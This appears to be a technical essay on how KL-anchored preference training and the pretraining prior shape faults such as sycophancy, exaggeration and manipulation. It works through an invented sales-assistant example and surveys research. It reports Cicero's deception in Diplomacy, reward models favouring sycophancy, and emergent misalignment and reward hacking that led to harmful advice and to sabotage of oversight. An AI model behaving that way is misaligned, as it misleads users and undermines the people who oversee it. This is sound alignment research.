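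A pseudonymous researcher, nostalgebraist, disputed this in 2023 after running the same questions on OpenAI's base models and finding almost no sycophancy at any size. Some of OpenAI's instruction-tuned models did show it. The two companies' training data differed, and the results may also depend on whether the prompt presents the exchange as a conversation with an AI assistant. Wei and colleagues (2023) at Google found that sycophancy increased with size in PaLM, a family of base models, and that instruction tuning increased it further. So some base models are sycophantic, but learning from human text doesn't seem to make sycophancy inevitable.

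Imitation cannot explain all of the sycophancy in today's assistants. Cheng and colleagues (2025) compared 11 assistants with people responding to the same accounts of personal conflicts and other behavior, and found that the assistants approved of the user's actions about 50% more often than the people did. If an assistant flatters more than people do, accurately copying average human responses cannot account for the excess.

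In *Conformity in Large Language Models* (2025), Zhu and colleagues adapted Asch's conformity experiments by showing models the answers of several other participants before asking for theirs. Every model they tested, base or instruction-tuned, conformed to some extent, especially when it had been unsure of its own answer. The instruction-tuned models conformed less, whereas Wei and colleagues found that instruction tuning made models agree more with a user, so tuning doesn't always make models more agreeable. Following the majority is sensible for someone who is unsure, and it is a fault only when the model had good grounds for its first answer.

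Evidence about base models is thinnest for manipulation, since most tests use assistants that can hold a conversation. One informative case is Cicero, a program Meta built in 2022 to play Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and often betray them. Its dialogue model learned from the messages in about 40,000 games between people. Meta's researchers tried to keep Cicero honest by tying its messages to the moves it planned, but Park and colleagues (2023) documented games in which it made promises it later broke, and one in which it conspired with Germany to trick England. Diplomacy players expect such deception, so these games aren't a sample of normal human dealings. But they show that a model can learn manipulation from records of people manipulating each other, and that a deliberate effort to filter it out may not fully succeed.

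### A drift toward the ideal

One line of research suggests that models also err in the flattering direction. In *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* (2025), the expanded version of their earlier paper, Sivaprasad and colleagues ask a model three separate questions about some quantity, such as hours of television. They ask for the average number of hours a person watches in a day, for the ideal number, and for simply "the number of hours of TV a person watches in a day". Call the answers $A$, $I$ and $S$, where $S$ is the sample. Their measure is

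$$\alpha = (A - S) \times \mathrm{sign}(A - I).$$

The second factor is $+1$ if the average is above the ideal and $-1$ if it is below, so $\alpha$ is positive whenever the sample falls on the ideal's side of the average. In one run GPT-4 gave an average of 3.5 hours, an ideal of 2 and a sample of 2.5. That makes $\alpha = 1$, and the sample lies two-thirds of the way from the average to the ideal.

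They asked GPT-4 these questions about 500 concepts in ten domains. The prompts failed for 10 concepts, and for 46 the average and the ideal were the same. Of the remaining 444 samples, 304 (68%) fell on the ideal side of the average, compared with about half expected by chance. The study also includes five Llama base models and their instruction-tuned versions, which makes it unusually relevant to the reference policy. The table gives the share of concepts with a positive $\alpha$.

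| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 53.9% | 60.7% |
| Llama 2 13B | 61.3% | 64.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 62.2% | 68.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.8% | 71.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 72.6% | 77.7% |

Every result except the smallest base model's is statistically significant. In Llama 3 70B, about 23 of the 28 percentage points above chance are present before instruction tuning, though in Llama 3 8B tuning accounts for half. The paper concludes that the drift seems to come from pretraining and that preference training strengthens it. Both the paper and the project's summary, *A Theory of LLM Sampling* (2025), list the origin of these ideals as an open question.

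The human research behind this study contains a familiar formula. Bear and colleagues showed people 100 amounts of time spent on an invented activity, each with a grade for healthiness, and asked for the first amount that came to mind. Of the models they compared, the one that fit the answers best was

$$P(x) \propto f(x)\, e^{v(x)},$$

where $f(x)$ is how common an amount is and $v(x)$ how good it is. This is the tilted distribution, with frequency as the reference policy and value as the reward. If a base model's text followed the same rule, its probabilities would already lean toward the ideal before any reward training, and KL-anchoring would lead to $f(x)\,e^{v(x) + r(x)/\beta}$. That is speculative, since a rule for naming numbers may not carry over to writing emails. But it gives a precise sense in which a text prior could be better than a record of conduct.

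### How much of the drift is real?

A perfectly faithful sampler can also get a positive $\alpha$. In the 2010 survey of lying, people told an average of 1.65 lies a day but most told none, so a person drawn at random will usually be on the ideal side of the average. The same is likely true of parking violations, drunk driving and other misconduct committed mostly by a few people. Sivaprasad and colleagues average ten samples for each concept, which reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

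Another problem appears when GPT-4 is given the human study's questions and asked for the first number that comes to mind. It put the average at 2,400 calories a day but gave a sample of 3.7, and for cheating on taxes it gave an average of $508 and a sample of $2.88. Most of its samples were close to 3 whatever the question. The samples fell on the ideal side of the average for 24 of 36 concepts, which the paper counts as significant, but with the same averages and ideals, answering "3" every time would have scored 26. The 500-concept study worded its question differently and may not share this flaw.

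Instruction-tuned models may also be unable to sample as the test requires. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) attributes this failure to instruction training and finds signs of it in the models' token probabilities. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro draw numbers from a standard normal distribution. The draws didn't follow that distribution, even when the model could see all its previous draws. A strange sample from a tuned model may therefore have nothing to do with ideals, so the base-model column of the table deserves more weight than the other.

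The most convincing evidence for the drift comes from an experiment in which the researchers chose the ideal themselves. They told GPT-4 about a fictitious hobby called glubbing and listed 100 people's weekly hours, with a grade for each. When the listed hours averaged 45, GPT-4's samples averaged 46 if more glubbing earned better grades and 31 if less did. When the listed hours averaged 245, the samples averaged 261 and 241 respectively. The difference persisted when the prompt warned against the bias. Since only the stated value of glubbing changed, neither skewed data nor a tendency to pick the number 3 can explain the result. The experiment shows that stated value can shift GPT-4's samples, but not that it shifts base models' samples to the same extent.

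Drifting toward an ideal isn't always good, either. Sivaprasad and colleagues had GPT-4 act as a doctor and estimate recovery times for 35 sets of symptoms. Its estimate fell on the ideal side of the average for 26 of them. The ideal recovery was usually shorter than the average one, so doctors who followed the estimates would discharge some patients too early. The same drift would make a forecast of how a landlord will react to a complaint less accurate.

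People may not share the model's ideals. In the comparison with the human study, GPT-4 gave an ideal of exactly zero for 19 concepts, while people did so for only one. For the share of high-school students who drink under age, people gave an ideal of nearly 14%. The correlation between human and model drift across concepts was −0.02, although the samples near 3 make that figure hard to trust.

### What models say they value and what they choose

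If models learn from text whose stated ideals differ from the conduct it depicts, their own stated values might not match their choices. In *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) tested for such a mismatch with 56 values, including loyalty, wealth and social power, in 132 settings that combined 12 countries with 11 topics. In one task, a model rated how much it agreed with a value in a given setting. In the other, it chose between two written actions, one expressing the value and one rejecting it. The researchers do not identify any of the seven models they list as a base model.

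The rating and the choice conflicted in 14% of cases for GPT-4o and 19% for GPT-3.5-turbo, with the other five models in between. The paper emphasizes F1 scores instead, which are 0.18 for GPT-3.5-turbo and 0.56 for GPT-4o-mini. These scores greatly overstate the difference between the two models, whose conflict rates are 19% and 15%, because F1 focuses on "disagree" answers, which make up only 20–30% of the data.

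The conflicts between stated values and chosen actions run in both directions. In 903 of its 1,106 conflicts, Claude Sonnet 4 endorsed a value and then chose the action that went against it, as one would expect from hypocrisy. In 1,385 of its 1,421 conflicts, GPT-3.5-turbo rejected a value and then chose the action that expressed it.

Some of these conflicts may come from the test materials. In one example, a model disagreed with "social power" at work in India but chose to make decisions for its team, delegate tasks and enforce deadlines, which could just as well be competent management. In another, a model endorsed loyalty in a religious setting in the United States but chose to criticize members of its group when it disagreed with them, which many people would consider compatible with loyalty. When 27 annotators with relevant cultural backgrounds checked 90 of the written actions and their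 explanations, they rated 88% of the actions correct. That 12% error rate is not far below the rate of conflict the study was designed to measure.

Shen and colleagues acknowledge that a forced choice between two options may oversimplify real decisions. Choosing a description of an action is also still answering a question, and the answers of Milgram's 110 respondents were a poor guide to what people did at the shock generator. A better test of a model's conduct would give it a task and some tools, then compare what it did with what it had said it would do.

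## What the KL penalty does to common faults and rare virtues

A prior learned from human conduct mixes good and bad behavior, and KL-anchoring changes the proportions by a fixed rule. Suppose a company trains a sales assistant on records of human salespeople talking to hesitant customers. In this invented example, 60% of the recorded replies are an honest pitch, 30% exaggerate, 9% manipulate the customer, for instance with a made-up deadline, and 1% candidly advise against buying. Suppose also that the product doesn't suit the customer the assistant is talking to, so the candid advice is the best of the four replies and the honest pitch is only acceptable.

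The tilted distribution is easiest to use when written as odds between two options, as GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, do:

$$\ln \frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \ln \frac{\pi_0(a)}{\pi_0(b)} + \frac{r(a) - r(b)}{\beta}.$$

The rescaling constant cancels, so each $\beta$ of extra reward multiplies an option's odds by $e \approx 2.7$, whatever the option is. The table shows the optimum under several rewards. In each row, the options not mentioned all earn the same reward.

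| Reward | Honest pitch | Exaggeration | Manipulation | Candid advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all four (same as the prior) | 60% | 30% | 9% | 1% |
| Exaggeration earns $2\beta$ more | 20.6% | 76.0% | 3.1% | 0.3% |
| Manipulation earns $3\beta$ less | 65.6% | 32.8% | 0.5% | 1.1% |
| Candid advice earns $4.1\beta$ more | 37.7% | 18.9% | 5.7% | 37.7% |

### Equal rewards leave the fault where it was

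If graders can't tell an exaggerated claim from an accurate one, the two earn the same reward and exaggeration stays half as likely as honesty. As with the late emails, changing $\beta$ doesn't affect this ratio. A developer who sees too much exaggeration can't reduce it by weakening the penalty until the graders learn to spot it.

Real training may not preserve the odds this exactly. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter language model to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. Across a range of penalty weights, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing only one number, and most settled on 1, which the starting model already preferred. The formula can't explain the runs that settled on 2, because the optimum never reverses the prior's preference between equally rewarded answers.

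Researchers disagree about what causes this extra collapse. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to the expected-reward objective, which the KL penalty opposes. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) found that GRPO rarely reinforced correct but improbable solutions. It attributes this to the optimizer, because the objective doesn't favor common solutions. In either case, training tends to favor the most common option. That would help the sales assistant, whose most common reply is honest, but it would be bad for the late emails, where the most common reply is the false excuse.

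### A reward that favors the fault

Now suppose exaggeration earns $2\beta$ more than honesty, perhaps because customers rate the conversation before the product arrives. *RLHS* (2025) describes how immediate feedback can reward deceptive or inaccurate information in this way. The odds of exaggeration against honesty rise from 0.5 to $0.5e^2 \approx 3.7$, so exaggeration gets about 79% of the probability the two share. Without the penalty it would get all of it, so the prior still does some good here.

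Reward models sometimes favor sycophancy, which is a fault. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. They had a model write 64 answers to each question that went along with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Because the model was instructed to write the agreeing answers, this result measures the reward models' scoring, not how often assistants flatter people. The scores also predicted how behavior changed when Shapira and colleagues sampled several answers from an instruction-tuned model and kept the highest-scoring one. Larger samples made the model more sycophantic on the questions where agreeing answers had scored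 higher, and less sycophantic on the rest.

They also give an exact expression for how much a fault grows. If $p$ is the fault's share under the reference policy, then at the optimum its share changes by

$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the averages of $e^{r/\beta}$ over faulty and faultless answers. The factor $p(1-p)$ is largest when the reference policy is undecided. With a reward gap of $2\beta$, a fault goes from a third of the answers to 79%, but a fault with a share of 0.1% reaches only 0.7%. So a mildly biased reward does most harm where the prior already contains a good deal of the fault. The averages can also mislead at small $\beta$. A few flattering answers with very high scores can dominate $m_1$ and increase the fault even when faulty answers score worse on average.

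Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting $\beta \ln(m_1/m_0)$ from the reward of every faulty answer, which is the smallest correction that stops training from making the fault more common. In the sales example, the correction equals $2\beta$. But it would only return exaggeration to half the frequency of honesty, because the aim is an assistant no worse than the reference policy. To do better, developers would have to subtract more. They would also need a reliable detector of exaggeration, and an assistant trained against it might learn to exaggerate in ways the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues derive the correction mathematically but do not test it in training.

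### A reward that penalizes the fault

If graders do recognize manipulation and it earns $3\beta$ less reward than the other options, its probability relative to honesty falls by a factor of $e^3 \approx 20$. Its share drops from 9% to about 0.5%, or one conversation in 200. The other options gain the lost probability in proportion to their shares, so exaggeration rises slightly, from 30% to 33%.

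No finite reward deficit removes manipulation altogether. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) presents this as a benefit: if every action has some probability under the reference policy, every action keeps some at the optimum, so the policy can't collapse. This is a drawback for harmful actions, though a moderately larger deficit makes them much rarer. Reducing manipulation to one conversation in a million would take a reward deficit of about $11.5\beta$, less than four times the deficit that reduced it to one in 200.

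### What it costs to change conduct

The odds show where the optimum lies for a given reward. Another way to see the effect of the penalty is to ask how many nats it costs to adopt a particular standard of conduct. Let $G$ be the set of options that the standard allows, and $\pi_0(G)$ their total probability under the reference policy. As with pass-or-fail rewards, the policy inside $G$ that is nearest to the reference removes everything else and scales up what remains, so that $\pi(y) = \pi_0(y)/\pi_0(G)$. The cost is

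$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_{y \in G} \pi(y) \ln \frac{1}{\pi_0(G)} = -\ln \pi_0(G).$$

Dropping both exaggeration and manipulation leaves the honest pitch and the candid advice, which have a combined prior of 0.61. The KL penalty is $-\ln 0.61 \approx 0.49$ nats per decision. Always giving candid advice has a penalty of $-\ln 0.01 \approx 4.6$ nats, more than nine times as much. The penalty for always manipulating the customer is only 2.4 nats, because manipulation is nine times as common as candid advice in the records.

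The KL penalty therefore makes it much harder for the assistant to adopt a rare virtue than to drop a common fault. Dropping two faults that make up 39% of human conduct incurs a penalty of half a nat, because an acceptable alternative is already common. Making a habit of something that one salesperson in a hundred does incurs a large penalty, even when it is the best thing to do.

This asymmetry does not hold for faults that nearly everyone commits, because avoiding them is itself a rare virtue. Removing a fault with share $p$ incurs a KL penalty of $-\ln(1-p)$, which is small for $p = 0.39$ but reaches 2.3 nats at $p = 0.9$ and 4.6 at $p = 0.99$. The penalty therefore discourages removing a nearly universal fault, such as the false excuse in the late emails.

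Making a virtue less rare also requires much less KL divergence from the prior than making it the norm. Raising the probability of candid advice from 1% to 10%, with the other options scaled down by the same factor, adds only 0.14 nats, while raising it to 50% adds 1.6. But when a product doesn't suit a customer, a 10% chance of being told so isn't good enough. Averaging over all customers doesn't help, because the optimum weighs reward against the prior separately in each situation.

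The KL penalty adds up over a conversation. Across twenty independent decisions, it is about 10 nats for always avoiding exaggeration and manipulation, and about 92 for always being candid. Software usually computes the penalty token by token from differences in log-probability, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, while the reward model usually gives one score at the end. A conversation that was candid at all twenty points would need a score about $82\beta$ higher than one that made the honest pitch at all twenty, just to be equally likely.

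Treating the replies as independent is pessimistic. Suppose instead that the 1% of candid replies come from a few salespeople who are candid every time. After one candid reply, a model that has learned this pattern assigns high probability to the rest being candid, so the total penalty for all twenty is 4.6 nats.

### How much reward candor needs

The honest pitch is 60 times as likely as candid advice under the prior, so candid advice needs a reward advantage of $\beta \ln 60 \approx 4.1\beta$ to become equally likely. If graders score candid advice 0.2 higher than the honest pitch, the assistant makes 49 honest pitches for every piece of candid advice at $\beta = 1$, and eight at $\beta = 0.1$. The two are equally likely at $\beta \approx 0.049$, and at $\beta = 0.02$ candid advice is 367 times as likely. GX-Chen and colleagues found the same kind of switch in a simulation with a common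 answer that earned 0.75 and a rare one that earned 1.0. By the formula, the preference should reverse at $\beta \approx 0.13$, and it reversed between 0.15 and 0.10.

They describe $\beta = 0.001$ as a commonly used setting. At that value $4.1\beta$ is about 0.004 units of reward, so if training reached the optimum, graders who consistently preferred candor by even 0.01 units would make candor the assistant's usual advice. The shift requires the same KL divergence in nats as before, but the penalty for each nat is only 0.001 units of reward.

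As $\beta$ approaches zero, the assistant chooses only the highest-scoring options that the prior allows, and the prior's proportions matter only for ties. As $\beta$ grows without limit, the assistant returns to the prior and manipulates 9% of customers, however strongly the graders object. In between, the penalty pulls toward typical conduct only where the reward doesn't distinguish between options, favors the better one by a margin that is small compared with $\beta$ times the logarithm of the prior odds, or favors the wrong one. In the last case the penalty helps, because it limits how often the assistant exaggerates for customers who enjoy it.

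### When raters prefer what the prior disfavors

Many developers skip the reward model and train directly on pairs of answers that raters have compared. The best-known method is direct preference optimization, or DPO, which derives its training rule from the KL-anchoring objective. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, show that the prior can slow learning here too. Let $\Delta$ be the log-probability of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one, under the policy ($\Delta_\theta$) or under the reference ($\Delta_{\text{ref}}$). With $\beta = 1$, DPO gives each pair a training weight of

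$$w = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,\Delta_\theta - \Delta_{\text{ref}}}}.$$

The weight starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the policy improves on the reference, even if the rejected answer is still more likely than the preferred one. In their example, $\Delta_{\text{ref}} = -3$ and $\Delta_\theta = -1$, so the policy still makes the rejected answer 2.7 times as likely as the preferred one, but the weight has fallen to 0.12. For a pair in which raters prefer candid advice to the honest pitch, the reference makes the pitch 60 times as likely, so $\Delta_{\text{ref}} = -\ln 60$. By the time the policy makes the two equally likely, the weight is 1/61, or about 0.016.

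Such pairs are common. Yuan and colleagues measured $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ on UltraFeedback, a large public set of compared answers. Even a reference model that had already been through preference training gave the rejected answer more probability in about 45% of pairs. Some of these cases may reflect length rather than quality, since longer answers usually have lower total probability. They replace $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ with zero whenever it is negative, so the reference has no influence on pairs where it gives the rejected answer more probability. They report an average relative improvement of 41% over DPO on tests of instruction following. The change would help a model learn candor, but would equally help it learn any rare vice that raters like.

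A mismatch can also arise earlier, when developers choose which answers to show the raters. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) studied how far a trained model's average usefulness can fall below the best achievable when users want different things. By their analysis, the worst-case shortfall can grow exponentially with how sharply users' choices respond to differences in usefulness. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues trace that result to a mismatch between the distribution of compared answers and the reference policy. Training is close to the best possible when the two match, and otherwise the worst-case shortfall in a representative setting grows only linearly with a bound on the log of their ratio.

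If candid advice made up half of the compared answers but only 1% of the reference policy's, that ratio would be 50 and its logarithm 3.9. Developers could avoid the mismatch by drawing the compared answers from the reference policy. But then only about 2% of pairs would include candid advice, and a reward model would have few examples from which to learn that such advice is good.

### Conduct the prior almost never shows

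Suppose the best reply appears nowhere in the records, such as recommending a rival's cheaper product. A language model gives every possible text at least a tiny probability, so the prior for such a reply is usually very small rather than exactly zero. If it is one in a million, the reply needs a reward advantage of $13.3\beta$ to become as likely as the honest pitch. When $\beta$ is small, so is the required advantage, and the formula suggests that a high enough reward will lead the model to give this reply.

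But training can reward only what the model writes. A run with 100,000 prompts and eight sampled answers to each would have about a 55% chance of containing the reply at all. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) looks for this limit by comparing reasoning models with their starting models over a thousand or more attempts per question. One trained model, ProRL-1.5B-v2, solved 48 questions that its starting model never did, but failed on 175 that the starting model had solved. Its training had included periodic resets of the reference policy, which should have loosened the penalty. Most of the improvement lies in needing fewer attempts. On a hard graph-coloring task, an earlier version of the model succeeded 96% of the time on a single attempt, compared with 12% for the starting model, but with 2,048 attempts both solved everything.

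Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, found a similar result with 20 released models on mathematics and physics. Problems that the starting model had failed in all eight completed attempts contributed at most 2.1 percentage points to the net gain. In Yang's own small training run, reward improved performance on a problem only after the model had produced a correct answer to it. Yang also notes contrary reports that prolonged training expands what a model can solve, and Wu and colleagues found a few tasks where it did. Candor may be easier to bring out than a hard proof, since a model that is rarely candid unprompted can still write candidly when asked.

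Several methods try to make rare options easier to reach. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2026) measures the penalty from a blend of the starting model and the current one, proportional to $\pi_0^{\alpha}\,\pi_t^{1-\alpha}$. If candid advice has already risen to 10% in the current policy and $\alpha = 0.5$, the advantage it needs to match the honest pitch falls from $4.1\beta$ to $2.9\beta$. In the paper's helpfulness test, a judge model preferred the standard method's answers to the starting model's 81% of the time, and the blended versions' answers 88–90% of the time. The paper describes this as exploring beyond the reference policy's support, the set of outputs to which it gives any probability. But the blend still gives zero probability to anything that has zero probability under $\pi_0$, so it only reduces the penalty on conduct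 that is rare but already possible.

*Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) objects that the KL penalty makes a policy copy the reference's exact proportions, and instead anchors the policy to the set of options that the reference considers likely. For the sales assistant, the result would depend on the cutoff. A 5% cutoff would keep manipulation in the set but exclude candid advice. GX-Chen and colleagues show that if the direction of the KL divergence is reversed, the optimum can include high-reward outputs with zero probability under the reference, though training would still have to find them.

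Their own method cancels the prior among good answers. It sets a reward threshold, picks the most likely answer $z$ that passes it, and gives every passing answer $y$ the reward

$$r(z) + \beta\left[\ln \pi_0(z) - \ln \pi_0(y)\right].$$

If the honest pitch and the candid advice both pass, candor receives a bonus of $\beta \ln 60$, which makes the two equally likely. In the experiment with 1 and 2, many runs with this change produced both numbers about equally often. But the bonus depends only on rarity, so if the reward model wrongly passed manipulation as good salesmanship, manipulation would receive a bonus of $1.9\beta$ and become as common as the honest pitch.

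## Faults that average out, faults that persist and faults that spread together

The shares in the sales assistant's prior changed only when graders rewarded some replies more than others. Software can also change them without any reward, through a setting called temperature. At temperature $\tau$, the software replaces each probability $p$ with $p^{1/\tau}$ and rescales the results to sum to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the policy unchanged. Lower temperatures sharpen it by shifting probability toward the options that were already most likely, and near zero the software almost always picks the most likely one.

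At $\tau = 0.5$, which squares the probabilities, the honest pitch rises from 60% to 79%. Exaggeration falls from 30% to 20%, manipulation from 9% to 1.8%, and candid advice from 1% to 0.02%. Since $p^{1/\tau} = p\,e^{(1/\tau - 1)\ln p}$, sharpening gives the same result as KL-anchoring with $\ln p$ as the reward and $\beta = \tau/(1-\tau)$, so it in effect rewards each reply for being common. This can still make an imitator behave better than everyone it imitates.

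### A chess program that beat its teachers

Suppose $k$ experts contribute equally to a model's training data. A model that imitates the data perfectly follows the average of their policies, and expected reward is linear in the policy, so

$$R(\bar f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i).$$

An average can't exceed its largest member, so this model can't beat the best expert. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves this, then shows how a low temperature can remove the limit. At temperatures near zero, the model picks the option with the most total probability across the experts, which amounts to a majority vote. If each expert plays well in some positions and at random in the others, the good move gets more total probability than any particular bad one, and the model can beat every expert. The proof also covers a single expert who knows the best move but sometimes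 makes random mistakes.

They tested the idea with small language models that learned chess from the written moves of games on Lichess, a free chess site. The models were never given the rules or a view of the board. Each was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500, where a higher rating means a stronger player. Each model then played 300 games against three levels of Stockfish, a strong chess engine, and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

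At $\tau = 0.001$, the models limited to 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. The model limited to 1500 did not surpass its data. Lowering the temperature raised the 1000 model's average Stockfish-estimated chance of winning only from 37.8% to 40.0%, but the gain exceeded five percentage points in some positions. This unevenness fits the usual view that weak players do reasonably well until they make one disastrous move. At the lower temperature, the model still chose the move Stockfish ranked first only 30% of the time.

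The third model probably failed because voting works only when voters make different mistakes. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes random errors, but that random errors alone don't explain the difference between players rated 1500 and 2000. In positions that came up more than 100 times, they found that moves varied less in the data with higher rating limits. The explanation is plausible but not established, because three models make a small sample and most middlegame positions occur only once, so nobody can measure how much moves vary in them.

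### What a vote removes and what it keeps

Suppose 10% of players make a certain blunder and the other 90% find the right move. At $\tau = 0.1$, the model makes the blunder about once in 3.5 billion games. Now suppose 60% of players choose the wrong move because they share a misconception. At the same temperature, the model chooses that move 98% of the time.

Experiments on conformity and obedience show the same contrast in conduct. Asch's participants went along with the group's wrong answer on 37% of the trials, so a model that imitated them but strongly favored their most common response would nearly always answer correctly. But 65% of Milgram's participants kept giving shocks up to the last switch, so a model that imitated them in the same way would almost always do so too.

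A fault can win even with a minority of the votes. If 30% of players make the same blunder and the other 70% divide evenly among three good moves, each good move gets only about 23%. This may matter more for writing than for chess, because honest explanations for a late reply vary, while the false excuse is a stock phrase.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, tested the favorable case with 100 simulated experts who wrote about an invented world. Each expert had 20% of the facts right and randomly chosen errors for the rest. A model fine-tuned on their writing answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0, but at temperature 1 it was about as accurate as a single expert. The experts' errors were independent by design, but the paper warns that real non-experts often share misconceptions.

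A theorem in *Odds Law* (2026) shows that adding voters can't eliminate the risk of errors with a shared cause, such as a misleading textbook they have all read. As the number of voters grows, the chance of a wrong majority approaches the probability that shared circumstances make each voter less than 50% likely to be right. Even without a misleading textbook, correlation reduces the benefit of adding voters. In that case, $n$ voters with correlation $\gamma$ are equivalent to only $n/(1 + (n-1)\gamma)$ independent ones, so with $\gamma = 0.1$, a million voters are equivalent to about ten.

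Votes among AI models have the same problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

Asking one model the same question repeatedly and taking the majority answer can fail too. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested this method with two small models on 198 hard science problems. Voting reduced accuracy on 57% of the problems for one model and 66% for the other, though overall accuracy rose slightly for both because a few problems improved a great deal. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared models with their reasoning mode on and off. In all ten comparisons, reasoning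 made two independently drawn wrong answers more likely to match, so agreement between a model's answers is weaker evidence that they are right when reasoning is on.

All these tests concern factual errors, and one remedy for shared factual errors may not work for conduct. Abreu and colleagues point out that a model can still learn the right answer if the people who know a topic write more about it than the people who don't, as lawyers do about law. For conduct, the people with the fault may instead write more of the relevant text. For example, people who often answer emails late write most of the late replies, and they may also have a practiced excuse.

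### Two faults in one character

So far we have treated each fault as having its own share of the prior, independent of the others. In people, faults tend to occur together, and a model that imitates people learns which ones do.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that 10% of the speakers in the prior are careless and 90% are scrupulous. Careless speakers exaggerate in 80% of conversations and conceal defects in 50%. Scrupulous speakers exaggerate in 10% and conceal defects in 2%. Within each type the two acts are independent, so a careless speaker who exaggerates is no more likely to conceal a defect than one who doesn't. Across all speakers, exaggeration occurs in 17% of conversations and concealment in 6.8%.

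Now suppose exaggeration adds $3\beta$ to the reward, while graders ignore concealment. The tilted distribution multiplies the probability of every conversation that contains exaggeration by $e^3 \approx 20.1$. The total weight of the careless speakers is then $0.1 \times (0.2 + 0.8e^3) \approx 1.63$, and that of the scrupulous ones is $0.9 \times (0.9 + 0.1e^3) \approx 2.62$. The careless share is therefore $1.63/4.24 \approx 38\%$. Although concealment earns no reward, its rate rises to $0.38 \times 0.5 + 0.62 \times 0.02 \approx 20\%$, three times the original rate.

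| Reward for exaggeration | Careless speakers | Exaggeration | Concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (same as the prior) | 10% | 17% | 6.8% |
| $3\beta$ more, one occasion | 38% | 80% | 20% |
| $3\beta$ more, three occasions | 95% | 97% | 48% |
| $3\beta$ less, one occasion | 2.9% | 1.0% | 3.4% |

A larger reward on a single occasion would not make matters much worse. The careless share can't rise above 47%, because scrupulous speakers are so numerous that they produce more than half of all exaggeration in the prior. Repetition is more dangerous, because if a conversation offers three chances to exaggerate and the speaker's type stays the same throughout, each rewarded chance multiplies the odds that the speaker is careless by 5.6. The link also helps the developers, since penalizing exaggeration halves concealment as well (last row).

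However, the formula alone predicts this spread only within a conversation. It treats each prompt separately, so a reward that applies only to sales talk would not change the optimal policy's answers about medicine. If real training does change those answers, the cause must be in the network, which uses the same parameters for every prompt.

### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code. Each answer contained a security hole that the user had not requested, and gave no warning about it. The tuned model then gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with code, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. Its answers included proposals of violence as a way to make quick money and arguments for wiping out humanity (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*,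 2026). Models trained on secure code did not show the effect, and neither did models trained on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching purposes (*Follow the Gradient*, 2026).

At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced the result and extended it to wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). Training GPT-4o on wrong advice in any of these fields made it broadly misaligned, while training it on correct advice did not. When asked how to make money fast, for example, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, running a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones.

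Wang and colleagues also found the effect when they used reinforcement learning on a reasoning model, o3-mini, with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. A reward is a single number, so it carries much less information than thousands of example answers. They therefore take the result as a sign that training drew on something already in the model. In its written reasoning, the trained model sometimes referred to itself as another character, such as one with a "bad boy persona".

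Developers don't normally reward wrong answers on purpose, but a model can learn to exploit a flawed grader, such as by passing a coding test without solving the problem. In a preliminary experiment with such a grader, Wang and colleagues found more deception and sabotage of oversight, though the model scored 0% on their main test of misalignment. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a model became misaligned after learning to exploit rewards in the kind of reinforcement learning the company uses for its products. They also found that later training on human preferences left the model misaligned in some contexts but not others.

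The size of the effect varies widely by model and dataset. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and tested each for eight kinds of misconduct, using prompts outside the training topic. They scored the increase in the rate of misconduct as a fraction of the largest possible increase. Averaged over datasets and kinds of misconduct, the score ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Insecure code, the first known cause of the effect, produced no misaligned answers to the eight questions that most studies use, but it did increase discrimination.

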